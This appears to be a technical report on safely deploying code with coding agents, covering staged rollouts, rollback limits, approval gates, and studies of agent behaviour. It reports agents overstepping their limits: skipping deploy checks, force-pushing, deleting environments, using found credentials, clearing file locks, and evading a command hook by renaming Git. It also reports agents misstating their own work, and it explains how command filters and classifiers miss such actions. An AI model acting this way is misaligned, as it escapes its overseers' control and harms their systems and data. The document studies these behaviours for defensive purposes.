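1. The pipeline installs the new version on a few servers and sends them 1% of the traffic.
2. For an hour, monitoring software compares failed requests, response times and completed orders in the two groups.
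3. If the groups look alike, the pipeline raises the share to 5%, then 25%, then 100%, with another wait and comparison at each step.
4. If the new version does clearly worse at any point, the pipeline sends all traffic back to the old one without waiting for a person.

Real schedules are often slower. Vercel's schedule reaches 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage, according to paddo. Amazon begins each wave of a rollout with a "one-box" stage, as AWS's *[DL.ADS.3] Use staggered deployment and release strategies* calls it, which may be a single server. A typical Amazon service takes four or five business days to deploy, according to Graphite, which sells code-review tools. Amazon's pipelines can also block deployments during chosen hours, which could have held the checkout page until Monday.

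Google recommends choosing perhaps a dozen measurements at most, starting with those that best reflect problems users would notice. Failed requests and slow responses are good choices for a website. Processor use is a poor choice because it can rise without affecting users. Engineers tend to ignore or disable a check that keeps raising false alarms.

Comparing the new version with the old one at the same moment works better than comparing this hour with the last, because traffic varies for reasons unrelated to the deployment, such as the day of the week. The length of the measurement also matters. If a canary runs for 30 minutes but the software counts errors over the past hour, the canary can fail because of errors that happened before it started.

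A new version that receives no requests produces no errors, so an automatic check shouldn't treat a lack of errors alone as a sign that the version works. AWS's *Monitoring deployments for automatic rollback* describes a configuration deployment service that returns to the previous version if an alarm goes off or has too little data to evaluate.

Automatic rollback suits unattended agents because it doesn't depend on the agent noticing the fault. An agent that runs a deployment script may finish its task as soon as the script reports success, well before customers report a problem. Rollbacks are common even at careful companies. The payments company Stripe deployed its payment services 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments, about 18%, paddo reports. Stripe didn't say how many were false alarms. Staff at the navigation app Waze estimate that canary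 releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*.

### What a small first stage catches and misses

Suppose the shop gets 1,000 requests a second, which makes 600,000 in ten minutes.

| In the first ten minutes | New version gets 1% | New version gets 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that reach it | 6,000 | 600,000 |
| Failures, if it fails one request in 5 | 1,200 | 120,000 |
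| Failures, if it fails one request in 10,000 | 0.6 on average | 60 |

If the fault is serious, the small stage prevents 118,800 failed requests at the shop. The fault is also easy to see, as long as the monitoring separates the two versions. In Google's example, a canary gets 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of its requests. This raises the error rate of the whole service by only 1 percentage point, which might pass for ordinary noise. The same failure rate in the shop's smaller canary would add 0.2 percentage points.

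The canary will probably not reveal the rare fault. With 0.6 failures expected in ten minutes, there is a 55% chance that the canary has none. The team would have to wait 50 minutes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A single failure is weak evidence of a new fault if the old version sometimes fails too. Suppose the old version fails on one request in 1,000. After 11 hours at 1% of traffic, the canary has handled about 400,000 requests, with around 400 ordinary failures, give or take 20, and 40 more from the new fault. The difference only begins to stand out from chance at about that point. If the team widens the rollout after ten minutes with no visible problem, the fault will cause 8,640 failures a day once the new version handles all traffic.

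The wait is shorter at later stages. At 25% of traffic, the new version handles 400,000 requests in 27 minutes, so a pipeline that measures again at each step, rather than checking only the first and then jumping to 100%, has a good chance of catching the fault before it reaches all users.

Waiting longer doesn't expose a fault unless the conditions that trigger it occur. A page that slows down only under heavy load will look fine at three in the morning, and a bug in the monthly invoices won't appear until the end of the month. Some faults never show up in the measurements. paddo cites Anthropic's account of changes that made Claude Code worse in early 2026. The changes passed several weeks of internal testing, and users' complaints revealed the problems.

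On a small site that gets one request a second, a 1% stage receives about six requests in ten minutes, too few to reveal anything except a complete failure. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare's latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* argues that smaller companies shouldn't stage their configuration changes at all, because the work slows down product development. A small company probably benefits more from a feature flag that shows a change to staff first, and from a tested rollback, than from a staged rollout.

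### A cleanup that reached every server

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had an outage on December 5, 2025, because one small change bypassed its staged rollout system. Engineers were gradually rolling out a larger memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size. Nobody needed the tool just then, so they turned it off through a separate configuration system that reaches every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025).

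The switch disabled a rule, and nobody had ever used it on a rule of that type. The software skipped the rule as intended, then tried to read the results the rule would have produced. This bug had existed for years. On an older version of Cloudflare's software, it caused errors on sites that accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

The change went out at 08:47 and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, but engineers didn't revert the change until 09:11. If the change had gone to 1% of the network first, and those alerts had triggered a rollback, roughly 0.3% of traffic would have failed for a few minutes.

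The engineers had followed a standard procedure, and turning off an unused tool looked harmless. A coding agent could easily make the same judgment and describe the step as cleanup. A guard that checks for deployment commands would not flag it, because the step only changes a setting.

In 2026, Cloudflare reported that most of its configuration changes now roll out gradually, with health checks and automatic rollback. The drawback for a security company is that a fix for an attack already under way takes longer to reach the last customers. That is a reason to keep a fast route for emergencies, but not to use it for routine cleanup.

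### What rollback cannot restore

Reverting a bad update doesn't always repair the machines that received it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that on July 19, 2024, the security company sent out a configuration update that crashed Windows computers, then withdrew it after 78 minutes. Computers that crashed at startup often couldn't download the correction, and people had to fix many of them by hand. About 99% of the affected product's Windows installations were back online ten days after the update, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Like Cloudflare, CrowdStrike had staged its software releases but not this type of configuration update, and it promised to start staging these updates too.

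Rolling back a website is usually much quicker, but it changes only which code runs next. Suppose a site takes 1,200 payments a minute and its new checkout page charges every card twice. Ten minutes at 1% of traffic produces 120 double charges, and ten minutes at 100% produces 12,000. Restoring the old page stops the double charging, but somebody still has to make the refunds, and confirmation emails can't be recalled. paddo adds mobile apps, because a company can't take back a version that people have already installed.

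Rolling back a deployment can make things worse if its migration dropped a column. The old version still uses that column, so it fails as soon as the team redeploys it. Turning off a feature flag causes the same problem if the old code path depends on the missing column. An expand-and-contract migration avoids both problems if the team keeps the old column for as long as it might need to return to the old code.

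Old code may also be unable to read data that new code has saved. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of a version that starts compressing data before storing it. The previous version doesn't decompress data when reading it, so the team can't simply roll back once the new version has saved some records.

Amazon splits such a change into two deployments. The first, called Prepare, updates every server to read both formats while still writing the old one. The second, called Activate, follows a few days later and switches the servers to writing the new format. If something goes wrong, the team returns to the prepared version, which can read both formats. The team can't roll back any further than that, so before activating, Amazon waits those few days and checks that every server received the first change.

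Some changes that need this treatment don't look like format changes. In another of AWS's examples, two servers send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are still running, and a developer changes the interval to ten. During the rollout, a server still on the old version receives no signal for more than five seconds, treats the other as down, and closes the connection. An agent could make this edit by changing one number, and the tests would pass if the test environment had only one server.

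Amazon also rehearses the rollback to find such problems. Engineers install the new version on about half of the test servers, then on all of them, and then reverse these steps, checking for errors at each stage. An agent could run this rehearsal without asking anyone, as long as the test environment really is separate from production.

### A deployment check the agent skipped

All these precautions depend on the agent going through them. Anthropic describes an entry in its internal incident log in which an agent's deploy command failed a check that runs beforehand, and the agent tried again with an option that skips verification. Anthropic doesn't say what the check was for or whether the deployment did any harm.

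The Karakun developer's agent did much the same when it retried a rejected push with `--force`. A skip option lets the command through whether the release or the check itself is broken. If a site is down and the check depends on the same failed service, an engineer may be right to skip the check and deploy the fix. But that decision requires knowing why the check failed, and an agent that immediately retries with the skip option hasn't investigated the cause.

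The user had asked for a deployment, but someone who asks for one normally expects the usual checks to pass, so the request hardly covers a release that has just failed a check. Anthropic uses the case as an example of what auto mode should block, because the command could affect shared infrastructure. The agent could still have read the error, fixed the cause, or left the developer a note.

The check was also easy to skip because it was an option of a command the agent typed. A check that runs in the pipeline, on a server the agent doesn't control, has no such option unless the team adds one.

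### Approval gates in the pipeline

A pipeline can also pause for human approval. On GitHub, a team can define an environment called `production` and name up to six people or teams as required reviewers. GitHub then holds any deployment job that refers to this environment until one of them approves it. If a reviewer rejects the job, the run fails, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*.

The agent's own settings don't affect GitHub's approval step. A developer can start Claude Code in `bypassPermissions` mode or Codex with `--yolo`, and the agent can push without a prompt, but the job still waits for approval on GitHub. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains that the job can't read the environment's secrets, such as the production password, until someone has approved it. If an agent edited the pipeline's configuration so that the job no longer referred to `production`, the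 job would run without waiting, but it wouldn't have the password.

A gate in the deployment pipeline works only if the production credentials are kept behind it and nowhere else. In the checkout example, the agent ran a deployment script from the developer's laptop with credentials saved there, so a gate in the pipeline would not have stopped it. To prevent this, a team has to remove production credentials from developers' machines and from secrets that every pipeline job can read.

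Several of GitHub's defaults also leave gaps:

- Administrators can force a waiting job to proceed, unless the team turns this off.
- The person who started a deployment can approve it if they are one of the reviewers, unless the team prevents self-review.
- A rule that lets only protected branches deploy has no effect in a repository without any branch protection rules. Every branch can then deploy.
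- In private repositories, required reviewers are not available on the Free, Pro and Team plans.

As with pull requests, preventing self-review means a colleague must review the deployment only if the agent pushes under the developer's account. If the agent has its own account, a team that wants a second person involved has to name reviewers other than the developer.

Staged rollouts work best combined with approval gates, because a reviewer can catch a deployment that nobody wanted and a canary can reveal a fault that the reviewer couldn't see in the code. If the reviewer approves without looking, the gate only adds delay.

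### Amazon's Kiro disruption

Amazon's engineers normally need a second person's approval before changing a production system. In December 2025, according to the Financial Times, an engineer used Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, without that approval, and a service went down. GeekWire reports that the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

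Amazon published a rebuttal that confirmed a disruption but blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, and only in one of 39 regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson told Reuters, in a statement carried by The Standard, that the event was brief and took place in mainland China.

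The newspaper also reported a second disruption involving an AI tool. Amazon said it was entirely false that this disruption had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. In March, Fortune (2026) described internal documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI hadn't caused it.

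Amazon's and its employees' accounts of the December incident conflict less than the headlines suggested, because both describe an agent with access that it shouldn't have had. Employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them, according to a repost of the Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon's rebuttal doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. That question matters much more for judging the agent than for choosing a safeguard. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

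## How agents behave without a guard

The Kiro disruption reached the press because a service went down, so cases like it can't show how often agents do destructive things that nobody asked for. In 2026 several groups tried to measure this, some by running agents on ordinary tasks without permission prompts and others by reading logs of real sessions. Their figures range from under 0.1% to over 90%, mostly because the groups counted different things.

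### Overeager actions and honest mistakes

Qu and colleagues call an agent's action overeager when it goes beyond what the user authorized. Suppose a developer asks an agent only to fix a failing test, and the agent empties the test database to make the test pass. That action is overeager because the developer didn't authorize a deletion. If the developer had asked the agent to empty the test database, and it emptied production because a settings file contained the wrong address, that would be an honest mistake about the target.

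Clearer names and separate passwords for each environment would help in the first case but not in the second, where the agent already knew which database it was emptying. Both failures occurred together at PocketOS, where the agent deleted a volume although nobody had asked it to delete anything, and the volume turned out to hold the production database.

In practice, it is hard to tell from a log whether an agent deleted something by mistake or knowingly. Qu and colleagues judge what the agent did, not why, so deleting a credentials file counts the same whether the agent mistook it for junk or recognized the passwords in it.

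### Ordinary tasks with a trap

Qu and colleagues built 500 tasks that an agent can finish without touching anything off-limits. Each task also contains at least one trap, such as the only copy of a password file in a folder that the user wants tidied. To check that a task could separate careful agents from careless ones, they ran three scripted behaviors on it, from cautious to aggressive. They kept the task only if the aggressive script set off traps that the cautious one avoided. They then tested agents on the tasks and used fixed rules, not a language model, to determine from the logs and files whether an agent had set off a trap.

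About 7,500 runs covered four products and six models, three of which ran in all four products. The overeager rate averaged 10.8% across the product-model combinations.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
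| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

OpenHands, an open-source agent, asks before it continues, while the other three products proceed by default. Sonnet 4.6 set off a trap in more than a quarter of its runs in Claude Code but in only about one in 90 in OpenHands, so a model's caution can't be judged apart from the software it runs in. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, so doing less work doesn't explain the lower rate.

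Asking may not explain the whole gap, because the products also differ in their built-in instructions and tools, and the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. The rates are probably a little high. A person who re-checked 50 runs found no overeager action that the rules had missed, but disagreed with about a quarter of the positive verdicts, all in one type of scenario.

The remaining three models were GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All six have successors, so the comparison between products is likely to stay valid longer than any single rate in the table.

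### Stating what the agent may touch

Qu and colleagues wrote 76 of their scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a short block stating what the user consented to. In the best-known result from this work, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 was overeager in none of the 76 runs with the block and in 13 (17.1%) without it. Removing the block raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

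The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. When Qu and colleagues also varied the wording, the folder contents and other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Results on the small set were also unstable, and MiniMax's figure fell from 21.1% to 6.6% in a repeat with a different random seed.

Qu and colleagues treat the jump mainly as a warning to people who design tests, because an agent that reads its limits in the prompt no longer has to work them out. It also suggests that users should state limits in their prompts, since a sentence such as "delete only the temporary files" is easy to add and seems to help. But a developer who types "get this branch shipped" has stated no limits, and few people can list in advance everything an agent should leave alone.

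### Instructions that don't name the target

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested how agents respond to vague instructions. They worded each of 69 operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a staging release, in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly the user stated the action, how exactly the user named its object, and whether the action would affect a contained system or a shared or production one. The files, tools and correct answer stayed the same. The agents ran in isolated containers without confirmation prompts.

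Leaving out the target did by far the most harm. The table covers only the runs in which an agent acted.

| Outcome | Target named exactly | Target left vague |
|---|---|---|
| Did the right thing and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Touched a wrong object | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Went further than the task needed | 31.4% | 87.0% |

One action can count in both of the last two rows. A vague target here is a phrase like "the old one" when several objects fit. The agents could usually see the candidates, and they picked a plausible one and went ahead. Similarly, the agent in the checkout example ran the migration on whatever database the configuration file named.

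Ji and colleagues report in their summary that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent, counting only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%, because the agents often stopped without acting. Most of the instructions were deliberately vague, so neither range predicts how often an agent goes wrong in daily work.

It is more worrying that agents were about as likely to act when the blast radius was large. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production ones, and the quality of their actions hardly differed either. They asked more often when they couldn't tell which object the user meant, but the prospect of wider damage didn't make them hold back, as it would a careful engineer. After blanket approval, a team therefore can't count on the agent to notice when an action is dangerous enough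 to need a pause.

How often an agent asked a question depended on both the model and the product. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% of its runs in OpenCode, an open-source agent, and in 45% in Claude Code. DeepSeek-v4 asked in under 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but in only 11% in OpenCode, where it more often ended with a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user questions.

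These were fairly small models, and larger ones may guess less. The scoring also allows only one correct action per task, so an agent that found another sensible solution could be marked wrong. Still, agents exceeded the needed scope most often in the categories most relevant to this report, in 60% of runs on deployments and traffic and 77% on infrastructure and monitoring, compared with at most 38% in every other category.

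### Damage in real sessions

Tests full of traps and vague requests are a poor guide to how often trouble occurs in ordinary use. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 that developers had made public. They used a language model to search the logs for points where the developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions, and found 16,118.

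In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.44%, or 1,361 episodes, caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, about one for every 1,900 sessions.

Most of the damage was broken code, which is not destructive in the sense used here. In about 250 episodes, the agent damaged the state of the project, for example by committing to the wrong branch or deploying the wrong page to a live site. In about 50, it affected an outside system. Nine of the 11 severe cases were in these two groups. In most of the 11, the agent crossed an explicit limit. One agent finalized a release without confirmation, and another rewrote Git history and deleted uncommitted work.

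The method behind the count of eleven would miss many cases, because Tang and colleagues could count damage only if the developer noticed it during the session and complained to the agent. The log would not show that a developer had restored a file without mentioning it, or that a colleague had later found two fixes missing. The severity labels are also rough. The labeling model matched the researchers' judgment in 64% of a checked sample, so the true number could easily be several times higher or lower.

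Among problems recorded as fixed in the logs, agents corrected 3% without prompting and 91% only after the developer objected. In nearly 23% of all episodes, the agent misreported its own work, often by announcing success too early. The low rate of lasting damage in these logs is partly due to developers who were watching, and an unattended agent has nobody to object to its mistakes.

The sessions can't show which models were worst, because many logs don't record the model, and nearly all the responses in the others came from Claude models. The number of episodes per user message fell over the period, but in a growing share of episodes the agent broke an explicit instruction.

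### Continuing a real session

Another problem with tests in made-up settings is that capable models increasingly recognize them and may behave better as a result. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) start from a real session instead. They cut the log at a natural point and let the model under test take over as the agent. No commands run, so a second model makes up their output. It also plays the user and steers the session toward a situation that might tempt the agent to overstep.

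A judge model rated the continuations more realistic than other genuine sessions 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions. The tested model voiced suspicion that the situation was artificial in only five of 900 continuations.

Lim and Neo tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three situations, with 100 continuations for each pairing.

- The user asks only questions, such as why a piece of code is slow. Kimi K3 changed files anyway in 31 continuations, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in six.
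- The server rejects the user's login during a push, and a colleague's login is in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's login in one to six continuations out of 100, with DeepSeek V4 Pro the most likely to do so.
- A file the agent needs to edit is read-only. All three models got around the protection in 87 to 94 continuations.

A read-only file can simply have the wrong permissions, and a developer might want the agent to fix that, so the last figure is less alarming than it looks. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra went further. It found that someone had set a flag that blocks even changes to the file's permissions, and recognized this as the reason for the failure. It then cleared the flag, edited the file and never locked it again.

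Some of the unrequested edits after a question changed only comments or documentation, but the figures for the colleague's login may be too low because in some continuations the agent never came across the file. These models usually did what the user wanted and stopped. About seven in ten continuations got the lowest score on a general scale of overeagerness from 1 to 10.

### Training agents to keep the user's edits

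Model developers have tried to train away some of this behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the task. Presumably the agent finds a change it has no record of making, treats it as an error and restores the file.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model not to revert users' edits. The model attempted many tasks, and training strengthened behavior that earned a reward. While the model worked, a simulated user edited files in ways that conflicted with the model's own changes. The model earned a reward if it finished without reverting those edits.

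OpenAI then measured how well three models preserved users' changes and avoided destructive actions. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75 (higher is better). The improvement is modest, and the models differ in other ways besides this training. If the score is the share of tests passed, the best model still failed one test in four.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the next generation got the same training. OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex command-line program telling the model to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still treats the problem as a separate safety topic. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as losing data. Those tests covered browsing and general computer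 work, so the improvement may not carry over fully to Git and databases.

The training described in the Codex cards is also narrow. It rewards the model for preserving edits that appear during a task, but the developer in the checkout example made the half-finished edit before the agent started. A colleague's commits on a server and a column of customer data are even less like the edits in that training. A model may well learn a general habit of leaving other people's work alone, but the scores don't measure whether it does.

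OpenAI and Anthropic still report overstepping by their 2026 models. Lim and Neo cite OpenAI's description of a GPT-5.6 Sol agent that copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job, although the user had only asked it to keep the job alive. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes rare attempts to get around restrictions. In one, a security hook blocked Git commands, and the agent got past it by giving Git the name `G`. Other guards that look for particular words in a command may be open to the same trick.

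### Rules files

Most coding agents read instructions from a file in the project folder, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, and many teams use it to forbid dangerous actions. The strongest evidence that this works comes from Lim and Neo, who repeated the read-only test with a rule, presented as part of `CLAUDE.md`, that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had got around the protection in nearly every continuation without the rule, never did so with it. Kimi K3 still got around it in 13 of 100. In one of those runs, it acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint and then reasoned that it needed to work around it.

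Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared a rules file with a gate, a filter that blocks forbidden requests whatever the agent intends. In the part about destructive shortcuts, the agent had a task to do on a simulated service, but its access token had expired or belonged to another environment. A more powerful token was in a file that the task didn't require, and the project's documentation described a destructive administrator command as an emergency procedure. The rules file told the agent never to use a credential it hadn't been given for the task.

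In October 2026, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model each worked through five such projects, for 15 runs per condition. The third condition used a neutral file of about the same length without any such rules.

| In 15 runs each | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate in place | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent tried the destructive command | 0 | 1 | 3 |
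| A token it had found reached the service | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Agent asked a person first | 11 | 8 | 9 |

Dhuri had planned to run the first two conditions both with and without the gate, but a script error ran them only with it, as the first row of the table shows. The study therefore doesn't show what the agents would have done under the rules file without the gate. One attempt versus none is also far too few for a comparison. No destructive command succeeded in any condition, because the gate blocked the one attempt under the rules file and the service itself refused the other three.

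In all five runs without a rules file, OpenCode used a token it had found. With the file, it tried to do so in one run of five, and the gate blocked the request. Dhuri rightly considers five runs too few to prove anything, but the result fits with Lim and Neo's. However, agents asked a person before the destructive step slightly less often with the file than without it.

Rules can also lower an agent's score on ordinary programming tasks. In Dhuri's tests of such tasks, one line of the file required a unique key on any request that might be repeated, so that a repeat would have no further effect. Codex applied the line to parts of the program where the task hadn't asked for it, and its average score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents tested on these tasks read the line more loosely, and their scores hardly changed. Codex's reading was defensible, since the file also told agents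 to choose the strictest interpretation when in doubt.

A rules file is a good place for facts that an agent would otherwise have to guess, such as which database is production, which branches other people use, and whether a read-only file is locked on purpose. Agents guess badly when the target is unclear, and a short statement of scope seems to reduce overeager actions, so a few specific lines are probably more useful than a general request to be careful.

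A team can't rely on the file to prevent an action that must never happen. Its effect varies between agents, and it can weaken under pressure, as it did in the Karakun developer's staged emergencies. Even zero violations in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, so a team whose agents meet a forbidden shortcut 50 times a week could still see one or two violations weekly. The team can tolerate an edit to a locked source file and fix it afterward, but if the shortcut drops a table of customer records, the team needs to withhold the database password or have something other than the agent check the command.

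## Checking a command before it runs

The software around an agent can check a command in three ways. A pattern rule matches only the text of the command. A classifier also uses what the user asked for. In trial execution, the software runs the command in a disposable copy of the environment and then examines what changed.

### Deny, ask and allow rules

The agent's software refuses to run commands that match a pattern on its deny list, asks the user before running those that match its ask list, and runs those that match its allow list without asking. Of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, all but Cursor had default rules for shell commands, from ten in OpenCode to about 150 in Claude Code.

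A Claude Code rule names a tool and usually a pattern, as in `Bash(git push *)`, where the asterisk stands for any text. According to Anthropic, the software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. If a company denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command to Amazon's cloud, a developer can't use an allow rule to permit `aws s3 ls`, which only lists files. For the same reason, a team can't deny all pushes and then allow pushes to one branch.

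Other products use a different order. Docker's agent software checks deny rules, then allow rules, then ask rules. If a developer allows all Git commands and adds an ask rule for pushes, Claude Code would prompt before each push, but Docker's agent would push without asking because the allow rule matches first. A developer who moves from Claude Code to Docker's agent with the same rules could lose the prompt without noticing.

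If the agent chains several commands on one line, Claude Code splits the line and checks each part. A deny or ask rule applies if any part matches, but the line runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed. An ask rule for `git clean` therefore still works when the agent changes folders first.

Many allow rules come from permission prompts. When a user answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same repository. For `npm test`, for example, the saved rule is `npm test *`, which also covers arguments the user hasn't seen.

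According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's deny and ask rules still apply in `bypassPermissions` mode, where allow rules have no effect. A developer can therefore turn off the ordinary prompts and keep one for pushes. If an unattended run has no way to show that prompt, Claude Code denies the command.

A pattern covers only the forms of an operation that its author thought of, so it can miss another command that does the same thing. Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule for a command "isn't a security boundary around the program". Zhong and colleagues found that such filters, which check a command's text rather than its effects, contributed to 52 of the 290 reports of file misuse they studied.

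Patterns can also be too strict, since a rule against hard resets blocks even those that discard nothing. They work best for operations that a team always wants to block or always wants to review.

Developers often write very broad allow rules to avoid prompts. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand. It found that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which can do nearly anything a shell can. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on, so the commands they cover go to the classifier. Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` stay in force, and the commands they cover normally skip the classifier. The `classifyAllShell` setting suspends the narrow rules too.

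### Claude Code's two-stage classifier

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in late March 2026. Since version 2.1.283, it has been the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, according to Soldani.

The classifier works in two stages, as Anthropic explains in its engineering post from March. In the first, a model decides whether to block the action, answering only yes or no. It is instructed to block when in doubt. If it answers no, the action runs. If it answers yes, the model gets the same material again and reasons through the case before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely necessary.

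On its own, the first stage of Anthropic's guard blocked 8.5% of harmless actions (the false-positive rate) and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones (the false-negative rate). Adding the second stage cut the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the false-negative rate to 17%, which Anthropic accepted to reduce interruptions.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's `CLAUDE.md` file and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups such as file reads. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own messages so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved it. It also leaves out the output of commands, mainly because an attacker could plant instructions there.

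Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the command output to the classifier's input. This made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the longer text gave the agent's own account more influence. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangers, but it blocked actions that the user had plainly asked for.

Because the classifier doesn't see command output, it often can't check where a detail came from. If an agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. It also can't read a script that was in the project before the session started. If the agent wrote the script, the text is in an earlier tool call, and Anthropic instructs the classifier to assess what the script would do.

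Anthropic has closed some of these gaps one at a time. Claude Code now adds the repository's status before a hard reset, as described earlier. According to Anthropic, it also blocks a recursive delete if the target is a variable whose value doesn't appear in the classifier's input. The agent can then rerun the command with the actual path.

The classifier's rules are in ordinary English. Anthropic divides the blocks into hard and soft ones. Nothing the user says in the conversation can lift a hard block, such as the one on sending private data to an outsider. Force-pushes and production deployments are under soft blocks, which a written exception or a specific request from the user can lift. A company can add its own rules in the same style, but it has to include the word `$defaults` in the list. Otherwise, the new list replaces the built-in one, so adding a single soft block would remove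 the block on force-pushes.

An individual developer's exception can also override a company's soft block. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends an ordinary deny rule in the settings the company controls.

### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal that usually names the rule. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user about further actions. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive refusals. Users can't change either limit.

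In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end the process if it needed to ask a person and nobody was present. According to the documentation from September and November, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so a team no longer loses a whole night's work to a few false alarms.

An unattended agent can also retry a dangerous action after it is blocked. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, there would be a 61% chance that at least one of five attempts succeeded. The true figure is probably lower, because the same classifier reads much the same conversation each time, so the attempts are not independent. But repeated attempts don't make a deny rule or a missing password less reliable in this way.

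### Why one test found 17% misses and another 81%

The 0.4% false-positive rate comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. The 17% false-negative rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions in real sessions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterward. That is about nine misses, so allowing only for sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

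In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as permission.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports a much worse result. Its test uses a similar idea to the study of vague instructions discussed above, which Ji also led. The 128 prompts ask for operations work, such as cleaning up old build files. Each prompt has a clear goal but leaves open which objects the user means, how far the effects may reach or how risky the action is. Agents working on these prompts made 253 changes, and the researchers compared each one with a fixed judgment of what the user had authorized.

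| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real sessions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues, all 253 changes | 81.0% | Not given |
| Ji and colleagues, the 160 changes that the classifier judged | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Part of the gap comes from actions that the classifier never reviewed. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without a check, and these made up 93 of the 253 changes. The miss rate was highest for cleanup tasks, at 92.9%. When the command-line tool for a task was unavailable, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state instead. A real project would usually have the tool, so the test may overstate how often this happens, but auto mode still allows these edits without review.

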